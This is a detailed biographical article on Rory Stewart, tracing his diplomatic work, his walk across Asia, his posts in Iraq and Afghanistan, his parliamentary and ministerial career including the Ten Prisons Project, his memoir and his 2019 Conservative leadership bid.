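# Rory Stewart: his career as diplomat, Conservative minister and podcaster

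## Before Parliament: Indonesia, Afghanistan, Iraq and Harvard

Rory Stewart (born 1973) is a British writer, former diplomat and former Conservative cabinet minister. Since March 2022 he has presented the podcast *The Rest Is Politics* with Alastair Campbell, once Tony Blair's communications chief. Before entering Parliament in 2010, he worked for the Foreign Office, walked across much of Asia, helped to run two provinces of occupied Iraq, set up a charity in Kabul and directed a research centre at Harvard.

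| Dates | Post |
|---|---|
| 1997–1999 | Diplomat at the British embassy in Jakarta |
| 1999–2000 | British representative in Montenegro |
| 2003–2004 | Coalition Provisional Authority, Iraq: deputy governorate co-ordinator in Maysan, then senior adviser in Dhi Qar |
| 2005–2010 | Founder and head of Turquoise Mountain, Kabul |
| 2009–2010 | Director of the Carr Center for Human Rights Policy, Harvard |
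| May 2010–Nov 2019 | Member of Parliament for Penrith and The Border |
| May 2014–May 2015 | Chair of the Defence Select Committee |
| May 2015–July 2016 | Parliamentary under-secretary, environment department |
| July 2016–Jan 2018 | Minister of state, Department for International Development (from June 2017 also at the Foreign Office, for Africa) |
| Jan 2018–May 2019 | Minister of state for prisons |
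| May–July 2019 | Secretary of state for international development |
| 2020–2022 | Fellow at Yale |
| 2022–2023 | President of the charity GiveDirectly |
| From Jan 2024 | Professor of the practice of grand strategy, Yale |
| From Sept 2026 | Professor in practice, London School of Economics |

British ministers have three ranks. A parliamentary under-secretary is the most junior, a minister of state is next, and a secretary of state heads a department and sits in cabinet. A select committee is a cross-party group of MPs that examines a department's work, so its chair holds no government office. "The whip" means membership of a party's group in Parliament, and an MP who loses it sits as an independent. The Department for International Development, or DFID, was the British aid ministry until 2020.

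### The Foreign Office and the walk

Stewart went to Eton and Oxford, with five months as a junior army officer in between. *Profile* (Knight, 2008) reports that his mother half talked him into applying to the Foreign Office, where he became one of 25 entrants on its fast track. Two years after graduating in 1995, he was second secretary, a junior diplomatic rank, in Jakarta, according to *Lunch with the FT* (Stokes, 2009). He stayed until 1999, through the fall of President Suharto, and then became British representative in Montenegro, which was still joined to Serbia, just after the Kosovo war. Some have suggested that he worked for MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, in these years. He denies it but concedes that the law would stop him admitting it if he had.

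In *Occupational Hazards*, an interview for the magazine *Traveller*, Stewart complained to Sohanpaul (2007) that a diplomat lives in the capital and so gets his picture of a country from its government and its English-speaking upper middle class. He estimated that 70 to 80 per cent of people in Asia lived in the countryside, and in 2000 he set off on foot to see them. Knight says he quit the service to do it, but the Carnegie Council's biographical note, *Rory Stewart*, describes him as on leave. The Carnegie account seems more accurate, since he told Sohanpaul that he later went to Iraq with the Foreign Office.

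Stewart usually walked 20 to 25 miles a day and slept in a village house at night. He had planned an unbroken route from Iran to Nepal, but in December 2000 Iran withdrew his visa and the Taliban refused to let him into Afghanistan, as Talking About Books' *The Places in Between* (2019) recounts. So he skipped ahead to Pakistan, continued through India and Nepal, and went back to walk across Afghanistan when he heard at the end of 2001 that the Taliban had fallen.

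Sources disagree on how long the walk took. Stokes calls it an 18-month sabbatical, the Carnegie Council gives 21 months, and *Recessional*, a New Republic profile from autumn 2009, gives nearly two years. Stewart's own figures are near the low end. In *The Places in Between*, his book about the Afghan leg, he writes that he had just spent sixteen months walking across the other four countries. Afghanistan took him another 36 days, for a total of a little over seventeen months. He also told Sohanpaul that he stayed in nearly 500 village houses, which at one a night gives a similar total. The longer figures probably include the gaps between legs. He can't have walked every day either, since the usually cited 6,000 miles would take only 300 days at twenty miles a day.

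The Afghan leg ran about 600 miles from Herat, in the west, to Kabul, in the early weeks of 2002. He averaged under 17 miles a day, slower than his normal pace, because he went straight through the central mountains, where deep snow still lay on the paths. In *One man and his dog*, a review of the book, Anderson (2004) thought "crazy" was the right word for it. Afghan officials in Herat questioned him and made him take two armed guards for the first stretch. After that, his company was mostly a dog he named Babur, after the Mughal emperor who had made a similar journey. He told The New Republic that he carried no detailed map because villagers might have taken him for a British spy.

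*The Places in Between* came out in 2004, won the Ondaatje Prize and spent thirteen weeks on the *New York Times* bestseller list. Much of it is travel writing, but it also argues that the foreigners planning Afghanistan's future knew little about its villages. Stewart had already made that argument in a diary for the London Review of Books in July 2002.

The diary starts with Ali, a Hazara, one of a mostly Shia minority in the central highlands. The Taliban had burned down his village and killed six people there, including his brother. Ali did not expect his guest to be interested in the deaths. He wanted to show him the village's Koran, which had been accidentally scorched in the fire and which nobody in the village could read.

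Meanwhile, in Kabul, the United Nations envoy Lakhdar Brahimi was proposing a multi-ethnic government that would respect human rights and the rule of law, and donors were discussing sums of up to twenty billion dollars. Everyone Stewart asked in Ali's village wanted the Hazara leader, Khalili, as president. When he pointed out that other ethnic groups would never accept Khalili, they could not suggest anyone else. The head of one large development agency told him that villagers cared only about their next meal and would take a donkey for president if it brought peace. Stewart granted that this sounded plausible, but thought it was politically convenient and described the villagers poorly. Many of those he met were ready to fight for their interests, and each valley had its own recent politics. In Ali's district, for example, power had just passed from a feudal lord to a commander with Iranian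 cash and weapons. Foreign staff did not know such things because they came on short contracts, did not speak the language, and stayed close to their jeeps on security advice. Some of their projects, like laying fibre-optic cable, struck him as absurd.

Stewart's account is strong evidence about the planners, because he could compare what they said with what he had just seen. It is weaker evidence about Afghanistan as a whole, because he took one route in one winter, mostly through the central highlands, and the later insurgency was based in the Pashtun south and east. The Hazaras he met were delighted that American bombing had driven the Taliban out, and he criticised the aid workers who assumed that Afghans would resent it, so the diary is not a tract against the war.

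### Iraq

Stewart supported the 2003 invasion of Iraq and went there willingly. The Coalition Provisional Authority, the US-led administration that governed the country until June 2004, sent him to Maysan, a poor governorate (province) in the southern marshes, as deputy governorate co-ordinator. He was 30, according to Maclean's' *Rory Stewart (Interview)* (2007). He later moved to neighbouring Dhi Qar as senior adviser. Sohanpaul writes that he "governed two provinces". That overstates his titles, but the Authority was Iraq's government and its provincial officials did the work of governing. Stewart organised elections, settled tribal disputes, ran development projects and negotiated the release of hostages. He spent much of his time dealing with a local warlord known as the Prince of the Marshes, who had fought Saddam Hussein for years and did not trust Stewart.

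In May 2004 militiamen loyal to the Shia cleric Muqtada al-Sadr besieged the compound in Nasiriyah, the capital of Dhi Qar, where Stewart was in charge. Three years later he told Sohanpaul that he remembered above all the noise of incoming mortars and rocket-propelled grenades, Kalashnikov fire outside and the defenders firing back, night after night. He found the wait for the next mortar worse than the explosion, because anyone who heard it land was still alive. He said he was not especially frightened because he had something to do, unlike the staff shut inside a concrete room. He came away respecting both the soldiers on the roof and the men attacking them.

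By then he was losing faith in the enterprise, and in 2007 he told Sohanpaul that he had been "completely wrong about Iraq". Although he had never expected to turn the country into Sweden, he had thought outsiders could at least do better than Saddam and leave it somewhat more democratic, prosperous and humane.

Stewart thought the operation failed mainly because of Iraqi nationalism and suspicion of the occupiers. He also thought the occupiers were not very competent. The army rotated its people out quickly, information was poor, and a civil service built for slow, peaceful business could not make the hourly decisions Iraq required. But he believed this was true of foreign interventions everywhere, and that people in Kosovo and Kabul put up with it. Parts of both still had no electricity years after the foreigners arrived, and residents blamed incompetence, whereas people in Baghdad assumed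 a deliberate plot to humiliate Iraq. Only a minority of Iraqis attacked the coalition, but the majority would not defend it. Stewart concluded that the foreigners should leave, because only Iraqis could make the political compromises the country needed.

So the lesson he first drew from Iraq was mostly about Iraq. In the same interview he still listed Afghanistan among the places where foreign muddle "sort of works out", a view he revised within two years.

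He told the story at length in *Occupational Hazards* (2006), published in the United States as *The Prince of the Marshes*. The New Statesman (2023) quotes his friend Emma Sky, who was in Iraq at the same time, as saying that he reworked his experiences into those of a "tragic hero". The 2007 interview gives her criticism some support. In it, Stewart readily admits that he backed the invasion, but he attributes what went wrong on the ground to bureaucracies, troop rotations and nationalism, and hardly ever to his own decisions.

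### Turquoise Mountain and Harvard

Stewart told Sohanpaul that Iraq had left him frustrated. When he returned to Kabul, he learned of a plan to demolish the old city, a district of mud-brick houses with carved cedar woodwork where people had lived for two centuries. In late 2005, with the backing of the then Prince Charles and the Afghan president, Hamid Karzai, he set up Turquoise Mountain, a charity to restore historic buildings and train craftspeople. The charity is named after a lost medieval city. During his walk, Stewart had come across villagers digging up what they took to be its ruins and selling the finds.

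He lived in Kabul for about three years to run the charity. He told Sohanpaul that the buildings would remind Afghans that their country had once been a source of civilisation and not a charity case, and that the work would also bring jobs and incomes. Besides restoring buildings, the charity put in drainage and water supplies, opened a clinic and a primary school, and helped craft businesses to export, as HuffPost reported after hearing him speak at a dinner. It also ran an institute for traditional crafts. A 2008 Brown University Library note on Stewart adds a new bazaar and galleries for the craft trades. By autumn 2009 the charity had 350 employees, according to The New Republic. These descriptions come largely from Stewart and his publicity, and the number of employees doesn't show whether the craftspeople earned more. But a clinic and a water main are easy to check, and nobody seems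 to have disputed them. Stewart told American senators in 2009 that development work in Afghanistan takes four times as long as planned and achieves a quarter as much.

He gave up the executive chairmanship in May 2010 but returned to the charity a decade later. In 2021 he moved to Jordan for two years to set up a project for it, restoring a Roman site near the Golan Heights to create work in the area.

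Stewart's time at Harvard overlapped with his work in Kabul. He had been a fellow of the Carr Center for Human Rights Policy in 2004 and 2005, and in July 2008 Harvard named him the centre's director and a professor of human rights. Accounts of when he became director disagree because he started the job some months after he was appointed. According to a biography on the book-exchange site PaperBackSwap, which is not the most reliable source, he took over on 1 January 2009 and left in March 2010, then kept an advisory role. Those dates fit the other evidence and mean he ran the centre for about fifteen months.

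He compared his teaching to that of a Victorian schoolmaster who drills boys in Greek before they go off to run India. Most of his public work was trying to talk the Obama administration out of its war plan. Secretary of State Hillary Clinton, the diplomat Richard Holbrooke and General David Petraeus all asked for his advice, but it had little effect. He complained to the Financial Times that it was like advising someone who had already decided to drive off a cliff and only wanted to know about the seatbelt.

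### The case for a smaller force in Afghanistan

By 2009 Stewart no longer expected things in Afghanistan to work out. He attacked the idea of building an Afghan state in *The Irresistible Illusion* (2009), an essay for the London Review of Books. A summary in The Rumpus (2009), under the same title, highlighted his comparison of Western leaders' speeches on Afghanistan with earlier ones going back to 1868, and his charge that the modern ones were worse, "exaggerating our fears, aggrandizing our ambitions". On 16 September 2009 he put his argument to the US Senate Foreign Relations Committee, alongside two experts who supported the war. The committee published the transcript as *Exploring Three Strategies for Afghanistan* (2010).

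Stewart began by laying out the logic of Obama's policy. The goal was to defeat al-Qaeda. If the Taliban took over, Afghanistan would again shelter al-Qaeda, so America had to defeat the Taliban. To do that it had to fight a counterinsurgency, which means protecting the population and building a government that people will support. A very small aim had therefore led to an enormous programme. Stewart objected that the programme could not be carried out and was not necessary to achieve the aim.

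He had given the military half of this in *Afghanistan* (2009), an article for the *Telegraph*. Successful campaigns like the British one in Malaya had closed borders, plenty of troops, support from the main ethnic groups, a credible local government and time, and Afghanistan offered none of these. To the senators he added numbers. The army's formula was "clear, hold, build": drive the insurgents out of an area, stay so that they can't return, then develop it. Afghanistan is about the size of Texas and has some 20,000 villages. Even 100,000 troops would come to five per village. The formula had worked in Iraq, he said, because Iraqi politics made it work. Baghdad had mass political parties behind it, and the Sunni tribes were under pressure and came asking for a deal. Nobody in Afghanistan was asking. (This was a kinder verdict on the later years in Iraq than his advice of 2007, which was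 to get out.)

Stewart thought that thirty years of investment in building a state might, with luck, bring Afghanistan's army and civil service up to the level of Pakistan's. Yet Osama bin Laden was hiding in Pakistan, protected to some extent by its claims to sovereignty. From a narrow American point of view, a weak state might even be easier to deal with.

Stewart proposed cutting the number of foreign troops from 90,000 to perhaps 20,000. They would hunt al-Qaeda and help the Afghan army keep the Taliban out of the cities, while aid for health, water, farming and schools would continue for decades. The New Republic compared this with the other plans under discussion. General Stanley McChrystal, the commander in Afghanistan, wanted more than 100,000 American troops, and Vice President Joe Biden's supposedly minimal option kept about 68,000. Stewart opposed a complete withdrawal as firmly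 as he opposed the increase. He feared that the increase would lead to a complete withdrawal, because voters would tire of an expensive war and abandon the country.

Senator Jeanne Shaheen asked whether America hadn't already tried a small counterterrorist force for most of seven years. Stewart said that it had, and that this had worked, since al-Qaeda had not attacked anyone from Afghanistan in that time. John Nagl, a retired officer who had helped to write the army's counterinsurgency manual, argued that it had failed, because with too few troops on the ground the Taliban had grown steadily stronger. Both were right about the facts, but they disagreed about whether a stronger Taliban was a problem for America.

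Stephen Biddle, of the Council on Foreign Relations, made what seems the best argument against Stewart. He said a haven is valuable to terrorists because a friendly government keeps spies away from them. Drones and special forces need informers, nearby bases and safe airspace, and America would lose all three if it lost the government in Kabul. This seriously weakens the version of the plan in which Stewart compared the counterterrorist side to American raids in Somalia. It does less damage to the version with 20,000 troops and a supported Afghan army, since there the government was supposed to survive. Stewart moved between the two versions during the afternoon, and his case would have been clearer if he had dropped the comparison with Somalia.

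Biddle's main reason for continuing the war was that a Taliban state in Afghanistan could help topple the government of nuclear-armed Pakistan. Stewart answered that Pakistan's survival depended on its own army, economy and politics. He compared America to someone in a room with an angry cat, Afghanistan, and a tiger, Pakistan, who beats the cat because he doesn't know what to do about the tiger.

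The committee was less hostile to Stewart than its later reputation suggests. John Kerry, its chairman, put his hardest questions to Nagl. Under his questioning, Nagl agreed that the manual's rule of thumb implied some 600,000 troops and police, most of whom he wanted to be Afghan, and that to his knowledge there was no al-Qaeda in Afghanistan. Kerry said he had not made up his mind. Senator Edward Kaufman was more sceptical. He pointed out that in Bosnia, which Stewart had cited as a success, troops had cleared and held the ground before anyone rebuilt it. Stewart agreed. He said Bosnia was a symbol of hope, but foreigners there had mostly revived what already existed, and in Afghanistan there had not been much to revive. Two years later he and Gerald Knaus, an Austrian analyst of the Balkans, published *Can Intervention Work?* (2011), which draws general lessons about intervention from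 the Balkans, Iraq and Afghanistan. Stewart based his part of the book on a principle he had already put to the senators, that nobody has a moral obligation to do what they cannot do.

Kaufman also asked how likely the Taliban were to take over the country and then threaten Pakistan. "Very, very low," said Stewart. He argued that the Taliban had no planes or tanks and had discredited themselves in office, and that the northern minorities were stronger than before. The next week the American television programme Bill Moyers Journal quoted his description of Afghanistan as "a graveyard of predictions" when introducing him.

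The Taliban took Kabul in August 2021. Stewart's forecast had assumed that a small foreign force would stay, so the Taliban's victory does not refute it outright. The United States instead did what he had warned against, sending more troops, tiring of the war and then leaving completely. For several years between the troop increase and the withdrawal, the foreign force was about the size he had wanted or smaller, and the Taliban spread through the countryside without holding a provincial capital for long. But he had also told The New Republic that the Hazaras, Tajiks and Uzbeks could keep the Taliban out of their own areas, and in 2021 the northern cities fell in days. He had underestimated how much the resistance depended on American support. That December, in *Afghanistan's troubles can't only be blamed on the Taliban* (2021), he recalled the winter of the first Taliban defeat and a village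 ringed with landmines whose neighbours had fled to camps in Iran.

In 2009 Andrew Exum, who took part in McChrystal's review of the war, made a different criticism. He admired Stewart's writing but thought Stewart had "a very limited view of Afghanistan" and of military operations there. Stewart did not expect to change the president's mind about the next deployment. He told The New Republic that he was aiming at the debate two or three years ahead, and that a minister for Afghanistan would influence it much more than a Harvard professor would. He had joined the Conservative Party that summer and was already running for Parliament.

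## Member of Parliament and minister, 2010 to 2019

Stewart had been a Labour member as a teenager and had never voted Conservative before he joined the Conservative Party. His parents had used his proxy vote for the Conservatives in 2001, against his wishes, while he was abroad. He said that Afghanistan had made him a conservative in the tradition of Edmund Burke, the eighteenth-century writer who distrusted grand plans for remaking societies. He got his chance when the Conservative leader, David Cameron, reopened the party's list of candidates to anybody who wanted to apply, in response to newspaper reports of how MPs had abused their expenses.

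Stewart first sought the Conservative nomination for Bracknell, west of London, but lost to Phillip Lee. On 25 October 2009 he won the nomination for Penrith and The Border at an open meeting, where local people could vote whether or not they belonged to the party. More than 300 people had applied, according to HuffPost. The seat was clearly attractive because it had elected only Conservatives since its creation in 1950. It covered much of rural Cumbria, up to the Scottish border, and was the largest constituency in England by area. Malcolm Rifkind, a former foreign secretary, calls it the nearest thing in the British Isles to the Hindu Kush in *Rory Stewart Entered Parliament to Reinvent Britain—But He's Failing*, The New Republic's profile of Stewart as a backbencher. Stewart campaigned there on foot, as he had travelled in Asia.

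In May 2010 he won by 11,241 votes. Two months later he had to apologise for telling the Scottish Sun that parts of the area were "pretty primitive" and that people there held up their trousers with twine. He said he had meant that Cumbria's beauty hid pockets of poverty. In 2015 his majority rose to 19,894, the largest in the seat's history, helped by the collapse of the Liberal Democrats, who had come second in 2010. In 2017 a Labour recovery cut it to 15,910, though he still took 60.4% of the vote. Throughout these years he wrote for a local paper, the Cumberland and Westmorland Herald, and in October 2025 he published a collection of the articles as *Middleland*, his name for the country on both sides of the Anglo-Scottish border. When interviewers asked him during the book's promotion whether he would run for the new post of mayor of Cumbria in May 2027, he answered "let's see".

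### On the back benches

Stewart's main local cause was better internet and mobile coverage. He secured a government broadband pilot for Cumbria in 2011, and in November 2013 the phone company EE announced superfast broadband for more than 2,000 residents and businesses in rural parts of the county. He also led the first backbench motion on extending coverage, which won more cross-party endorsements than any earlier backbench motion. The government was about to auction 4G radio frequencies, and Stewart wanted it to require the phone companies to cover 98% of the population. A select committee backed him in 2011, and in 2012 the regulator, Ofcom, included the figure in its plans for the auction. In March 2018 Ofcom announced that coverage had reached the target.

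A regulator wrote that rule and a phone company carried it out, so Stewart deserves only part of the credit. But he had asked for a specific coverage target while the government could still demand one. The target suited places like Penrith poorly because it was based on population rather than land area, so companies could meet it and still leave the emptiest valleys without a signal.

He sat on the Foreign Affairs Committee from 2010 to 2014. During that time he chaired Le Cercle, a private transatlantic group, without declaring his membership. In May 2014 MPs of all parties elected him chair of the Defence Committee. At 41 he was the youngest select committee chair in parliamentary history, and the first from the 2010 intake. The post gave him a platform but no power over the government. Stewart argued for a stronger response to Russia's aggression in Ukraine, and the committee called Britain's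 commitments to Iraq and Syria "strikingly modest". He had spent 2009 arguing against a bigger war in Afghanistan, but had still favoured some involvement there. The committee's clearest success was securing an amendment that gave more powers to a new ombudsman for complaints within the armed forces.

In autumn 2023 Stewart told Bronwen Maddox, the director of Chatham House, a foreign policy institute in London, that his party had punished him for voting against the government's plan to reform the House of Lords by refusing to promote him for four years. He actually joined the government in May 2015, less than three years after the July 2012 vote.

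### Environment, aid and Africa

His first post was parliamentary under-secretary at the environment department, where he was responsible for floods, water, waste, forests and national parks. On 5 October 2015 he introduced a five pence charge for plastic bags in England. The government expected it to cut their use by up to 80%, and use fell by 85%. Stewart had inherited the policy from the previous government, which had announced it two years earlier. He also contributed to the first draft of a 25-year environment plan, arguing for protecting small family sheep farms as well as wildlife.

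Stewart was floods minister when Storm Desmond flooded much of Cumbria, including parts of his own constituency, in December 2015. He set up a partnership to plan the county's long-term defences. The government then found an extra £700 million for flood defence nationally, which Stewart said was the result of a "political calculation" and might not have to meet the usual strict tests of value for money. The Environmental Audit Committee criticised the statement. The tests are meant to direct money to where it prevents the most damage, and without them it may go to the places that flooded most recently or complained most. Stewart was candid about a real problem, but as floods minister he was partly responsible for it.

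In July 2016 Theresa May, the new prime minister, made him minister of state at DFID, in charge of aid to Asia and the Middle East. For once he knew more about a subject than the people briefing him. He told Chatham House that, at the end of his first week, officials asked him to approve £76 million for training the Afghan police. He considered the force hopelessly corrupt and knew that it lost close to 30% of its men a year, so he told the officials to find a health or education project instead. Expecting the British ambassador in Kabul to go around him, he persuaded the foreign, home and development secretaries to block the money. Three months later the ambassador got the National Security Council to approve it.

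Stewart says officials had already made the decision and wanted only a signature. His judgement of the police looks right, since they collapsed in 2021 along with the rest of the Afghan state. But the National Security Council is a committee of senior ministers chaired by the prime minister. If it approved the money, elected politicians overruled a junior colleague, which is how the system should work when they disagree. The episode is better evidence that an ambassador could out-lobby Stewart than that ministers had no power.

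From June 2017 he was also a Foreign Office minister, responsible for both embassies and aid programmes in Africa. He was the main force behind a new government strategy for Africa and pushed for more diplomats there. In November 2017 he became the first foreign dignitary to meet Emmerson Mnangagwa, who had just replaced Robert Mugabe as president of Zimbabwe. Stewart pressed him for political reform and a fair election. The election took place the next July, when Stewart had been prisons minister for half a year, and soldiers killed six people in the unrest that followed.

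### The Ten Prisons Project

Stewart became minister of state for prisons and probation in England and Wales in January 2018. An inspector had just called Liverpool prison the worst he had ever seen, with rats, broken windows and heaps of rubbish. The Ministry of Justice's *Safety in Custody Statistics, England and Wales* (2018) recorded 31,025 prison assaults in the year to March 2018, up 16% on the previous year and the highest figure on record. Self-harm was also at a record high.

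After some months he decided to concentrate on ten prisons: Hull, Humber, Leeds, Lindholme, Moorland, Wealstun, Nottingham, Ranby, Isis and Wormwood Scrubs. On the day of the launch, 17 August 2018, he made a promise about drugs and violence in the ten, telling BBC News, "I will quit if I haven't succeeded in 12 months" (quoted in Sky News, *Prisons minister Rory Stewart promises to quit if prison reforms fail*, 2018). Six months later, in the Ministry of Justice's *"Significant progress" made at 10 of most challenging prisons* (2019), he recalled a milder promise that didn't mention drugs: to resign "if violence did not start to fall within a year".

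The project had £10 million, with £6 million for keeping drugs out, £3 million for repairing and cleaning the buildings, and £1 million for training governors and staff, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Minister announces '10 Prisons Project' to develop new model of excellence* (2018). The £6 million bought body scanners, sniffer dogs and machines that detect drugs soaked into paper or clothing. Some of the repairs were very basic. The governor of Isis prison said she was surprised by how much toilet seats with lids pleased her prisoners.

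The Howard League for Penal Reform, a charity, disliked this division of the money from the start. Frances Crook, its chief executive, complained in the Howard League (2018) response that most of it would go on "locks, bolts and barbed wire", when safety depended on relationships between officers and prisoners. Stewart later came close to her view. According to the minutes in the Prison Reform Trust's *March 2019 — Progress On The 10 Prisons Project* (2019), he told a group of peers that he had worried first about the buildings, then about drugs and violence, before concluding that "the real core of it was staff". He had budgeted the least money for staff. He said that on a typical landing 85% of officers had been in the job for less than a year. So he had officers write a plain guide to the work, and sent about 60 experienced ones on a two-week coaching course, after which they worked alongside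 the recruits.

The Ministry of Justice published the outcome on 22 August 2019. The figures in the table come from its *Results from the 10 Prisons Project* (2019) and the accompanying press release, *10 Prisons Project sees drops in violence and drugs* (2019).

| Measure | Summer 2018 | Spring 2019 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assaults a month, ten prisons | 399 | 331 | −17% |
| Assaults a month per 1,000 prisoners, ten prisons | 42.9 | 36.1 | −16% |
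| Assault rate, all prisons | | | −8% |
| Positive random drug tests, ten prisons | 26.5% (August) | 13.4% (March) | −50% |

Since violence was falling everywhere, the ten prisons would probably have improved somewhat without the project. If they had only matched the national trend, they would have had about 367 assaults a month in spring 2019 instead of 331. That leaves the project with a possible effect of 36 fewer assaults a month, or three or four per prison, which is about half of the headline fall. (The true gap is a little wider, because the national figure includes the ten.)

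Even this effect is uncertain because of how Stewart chose the prisons. Most were in serious trouble, and a prison at its worst tends to improve whatever anyone does. Peter Dawson, director of the Prison Reform Trust, another charity, said in *PRT comment* (2019) that ministers could always "yank a very poor prison back from the abyss" temporarily. But this can't fully explain the results, because it should have helped the worst prisons most. Nottingham and Wormwood Scrubs, two of the hardest in the country, had more assaults at the end than at the beginning. Hull, which had been doing well, stayed level, while Lindholme and Isis each had 46% fewer assaults.

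Stewart also chose neighbouring prisons, mostly in Yorkshire, because dealers who can't get drugs into one prison try the next. If some dealers moved on to prisons outside the project, the ten would look better than the rest partly because the rest had got worse. But the real fall in assaults may have been larger than the published one. Audits had found that prisons were failing to record about 10% of assaults, and several of the ten, especially Nottingham, began recording them more thoroughly during the project.

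The drop in positive drug tests is too big to be due to sampling error. The ministry was 95% confident that the true rate in March 2019 was between 10.4% and 16.3%, well below the starting rate. But the comparison is between two single months and ends before the year was over.

The ten prisons probably improved faster because of the project, but the results don't show how much of that was due to the scanners, the coaches, the extra money or a minister watching the figures every week. Stewart thought his promise to resign had made the difference. He told Chatham House that he had struggled for months before it, and that afterwards he got a special team, an operations room and weekly data.

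Stewart left the job before the deadline, on 1 May 2019, one month into the final three months of measurement, and by August he was out of the government. Dunton (2019), in *MoJ hits '10 Prisons' drugs and violence targets*, noted that he would have been able to stay in the job. However, the promise covered only ten of more than a hundred prisons. The whole system had a record 34,223 assaults in 2018, according to the Howard League's *Self-injury and assaults in prisons rise to new record levels* (2019), and Stewart had been in charge for nearly all of that year.

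INQUEST, a charity concerned with deaths in custody, made the harshest criticism. It called the project a "fundamentally flawed vanity project" because deaths in the ten prisons had risen by 20%. Prisons nationally had 310 deaths in the year to June 2018, more than half of them from natural causes, and the ten held about a ninth of all prisoners. A 20% rise would therefore be around seven deaths, which could easily be chance. INQUEST also objected that the project tackled violence and crime without considering what fosters them in prison. The Howard League (2019) welcomed the fall in violence in seven prisons and asked for a proper review of whether the money could have done more elsewhere.

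No full public review seems to have followed. In the House of Commons Justice Committee's *Prison Governance* (2020), MPs complained that the ministry had published no evaluation of the leadership training, and the government replied that an internal one had found it successful. The project ended in August 2019, but the Ministry of Justice sent its coaches to six prisons, including Wormwood Scrubs, under a successor scheme in 2020. Prisons in England and Wales had 30,820 assaults in the year to March 2026, by the Howard League's account of the official figures, almost exactly as many as in the year before Stewart's project began.

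### Twelve weeks in cabinet

Theresa May promoted Stewart to secretary of state for international development on 1 May 2019. He ran for the party leadership while in the post, and resigned on 24 July rather than serve under Boris Johnson. He aimed to double Britain's aid spending on climate and the environment, to put more staff who spoke the local languages into the countries receiving aid, and to contain an Ebola outbreak in the eastern Democratic Republic of Congo. Within about two months he had written all three aims into the department's official plan.

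Stewart told Chatham House that discussion and persuasion would never have produced the climate pledge. Instead he announced it on television, repeated it to a parliamentary committee and then insisted that it go into the plan. In September 2019, after Stewart had left the government, Johnson promised the United Nations that Britain would double its international climate finance to £11.6 billion over five years. It is hard to tell how much of this was Stewart's doing, but he had at least made the pledge awkward to drop.

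He raised Britain's contribution to the Ebola response, sought money from other donors at meetings in Paris and Geneva, and visited the affected towns of Beni and Butembo. In early July he called on the World Health Organization to declare an international emergency, which it did on 17 July. The outbreak ended in June 2020, after more than 2,200 deaths. Britain was one of many donors, so his part in ending the outbreak was probably small.

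The plan for more staff abroad had the worst luck, since Johnson merged DFID into the Foreign Office in September 2020.

### *Politics on the Edge*

Stewart published his memoir of these years in September 2023. The American edition has a more self-mocking title, *How Not to Be a Politician*. The New York Review of Books compared it with Michael Ignatieff's book about failing to become prime minister of Canada.

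Its diagnosis, as Stewart summarised it at Chatham House, begins with the ordinary MP, who has no budget or legal power in the constituency but campaigns as if he could fix potholes. In Parliament he follows his party's voting instructions 98% of the time. If he becomes a minister, he finds officials who do not expect to take instructions from him. Stewart thought they had good reasons, because most ministers know little about their subject and leave before they can learn. He had himself held five posts in fifty months. He had made much the same complaint about foreign aid workers in Kabul in 2002 and about the army in Iraq.

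His best example is Yemen. About two months into his first job at DFID, he noticed that Britain was spending over £100 million a year there with no officials in the country. His staff said they monitored the projects by talking to Yemenis on Skype. He asked to see even two minutes of one such conversation, but they had still not shown him any when he moved to another post. In this story, unlike the one about the Afghan police, no senior minister overruled him. This is only his account, though, and serving officials are not free to answer a former minister's memoir in public. Stewart admitted that he was arguing from "anecdotes, or parables".

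Parts of his record count against the argument. He made fun of retiring MPs whose proudest achievement was a lift at the local railway station, but he had helped to get disabled access at Penrith station, which may matter to people who can't climb stairs. His campaign for mobile coverage also shows that a backbencher can change national policy if he picks the right moment. And he may have lost some of his battles for a more personal reason. The New Statesman described him as having followers in the media and universities but few in his own party.

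Stewart believed that government had worked better until the early 1990s, while ministers and senior officials still came from similar backgrounds and respected each other. Maddox replied that there were good reasons for leaving that patrician world behind. Stewart got results by going over officials' heads to the public, but this worried him because it relied on the "three word slogans" he disliked in populists.

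Most reviewers admired the book. Luke Harding in the Guardian found its conclusions hard to dispute, and Gideon Rachman in the Financial Times expected it to become a classic. Joyce McMillan of The Scotsman praised the writing but thought that Stewart's distrust of ideology stopped him from explaining why the state had decayed. She blamed underfunding and years of Conservative attacks on "big government". Stewart's own account of the prisons supports her. When he told the peers in March 2019 why violence had got out of control, he named staff cuts first, and he dated the steepest fall in officer numbers to between 2010 and 2012, under the government he supported as a new MP.

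## The 2019 leadership contest and the break with the Conservative Party

On 2 May 2019, his second day in the cabinet, Stewart announced that he would run to succeed Theresa May as Conservative leader and prime minister once she stepped down. May had agreed a withdrawal deal with the European Union, but the House of Commons had rejected it three times, and Conservative voters were losing patience. In the European Parliament elections on 23 May, the party came fifth with 8.8% of the vote, while the newly formed Brexit Party came first with 30.5%, as Heppell, Roe-Crines and Jeffery recount in *The Conservative Party Leadership Election of 2019* (2022). May announced her resignation the next day.

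Conservatives usually choose a leader in two stages. MPs vote in a series of secret ballots until two candidates remain, and then the party's members choose between them. The 1922 Committee, which represents backbench Conservative MPs, sets the rules for the MPs' ballots for each contest. These rules are not in any public document, according to the House of Commons Library. In 2019 a candidate needed nominations from eight MPs, then at least 17 votes in the first ballot and 33 in the second, or roughly 5% and 10% of the party's 313 MPs. Whoever came last in any ballot also dropped out. Ten candidates qualified, the largest field since the party began holding such ballots in 1965.

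### A compromise on Brexit

Stewart had voted Remain in the 2016 referendum, but he thought the result obliged Britain to leave. He wanted it to stay close to Europe afterwards. May's agreement suited him because it took Britain out of the EU's political institutions and gave it control of immigration while limiting the damage to the economy. After the Commons rejected it, he argued for a customs union with the EU, which would have kept trade in goods free of tariffs but stopped Britain from setting its own. When MPs could not agree on that or anything else, he proposed a citizens' assembly, in which ordinary people chosen by lot would hear the evidence and recommend what to do.

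Stewart opposed both a second referendum and a no-deal Brexit, which means leaving the EU without an agreement on the terms. In *The Conservative Party leadership election & Brexit*, Usherwood (2019) rated the "hardness" of each candidate's position from nought to four. Stewart scored nought, the lowest of the ten.

Several of Stewart's rivals promised to get a better Brexit agreement and, failing that, to leave without one. Stewart said that the EU was not offering another agreement and that leaving without one would be catastrophic. He argued that whoever won would therefore have to get something like May's agreement through the Commons, and ought to admit it.

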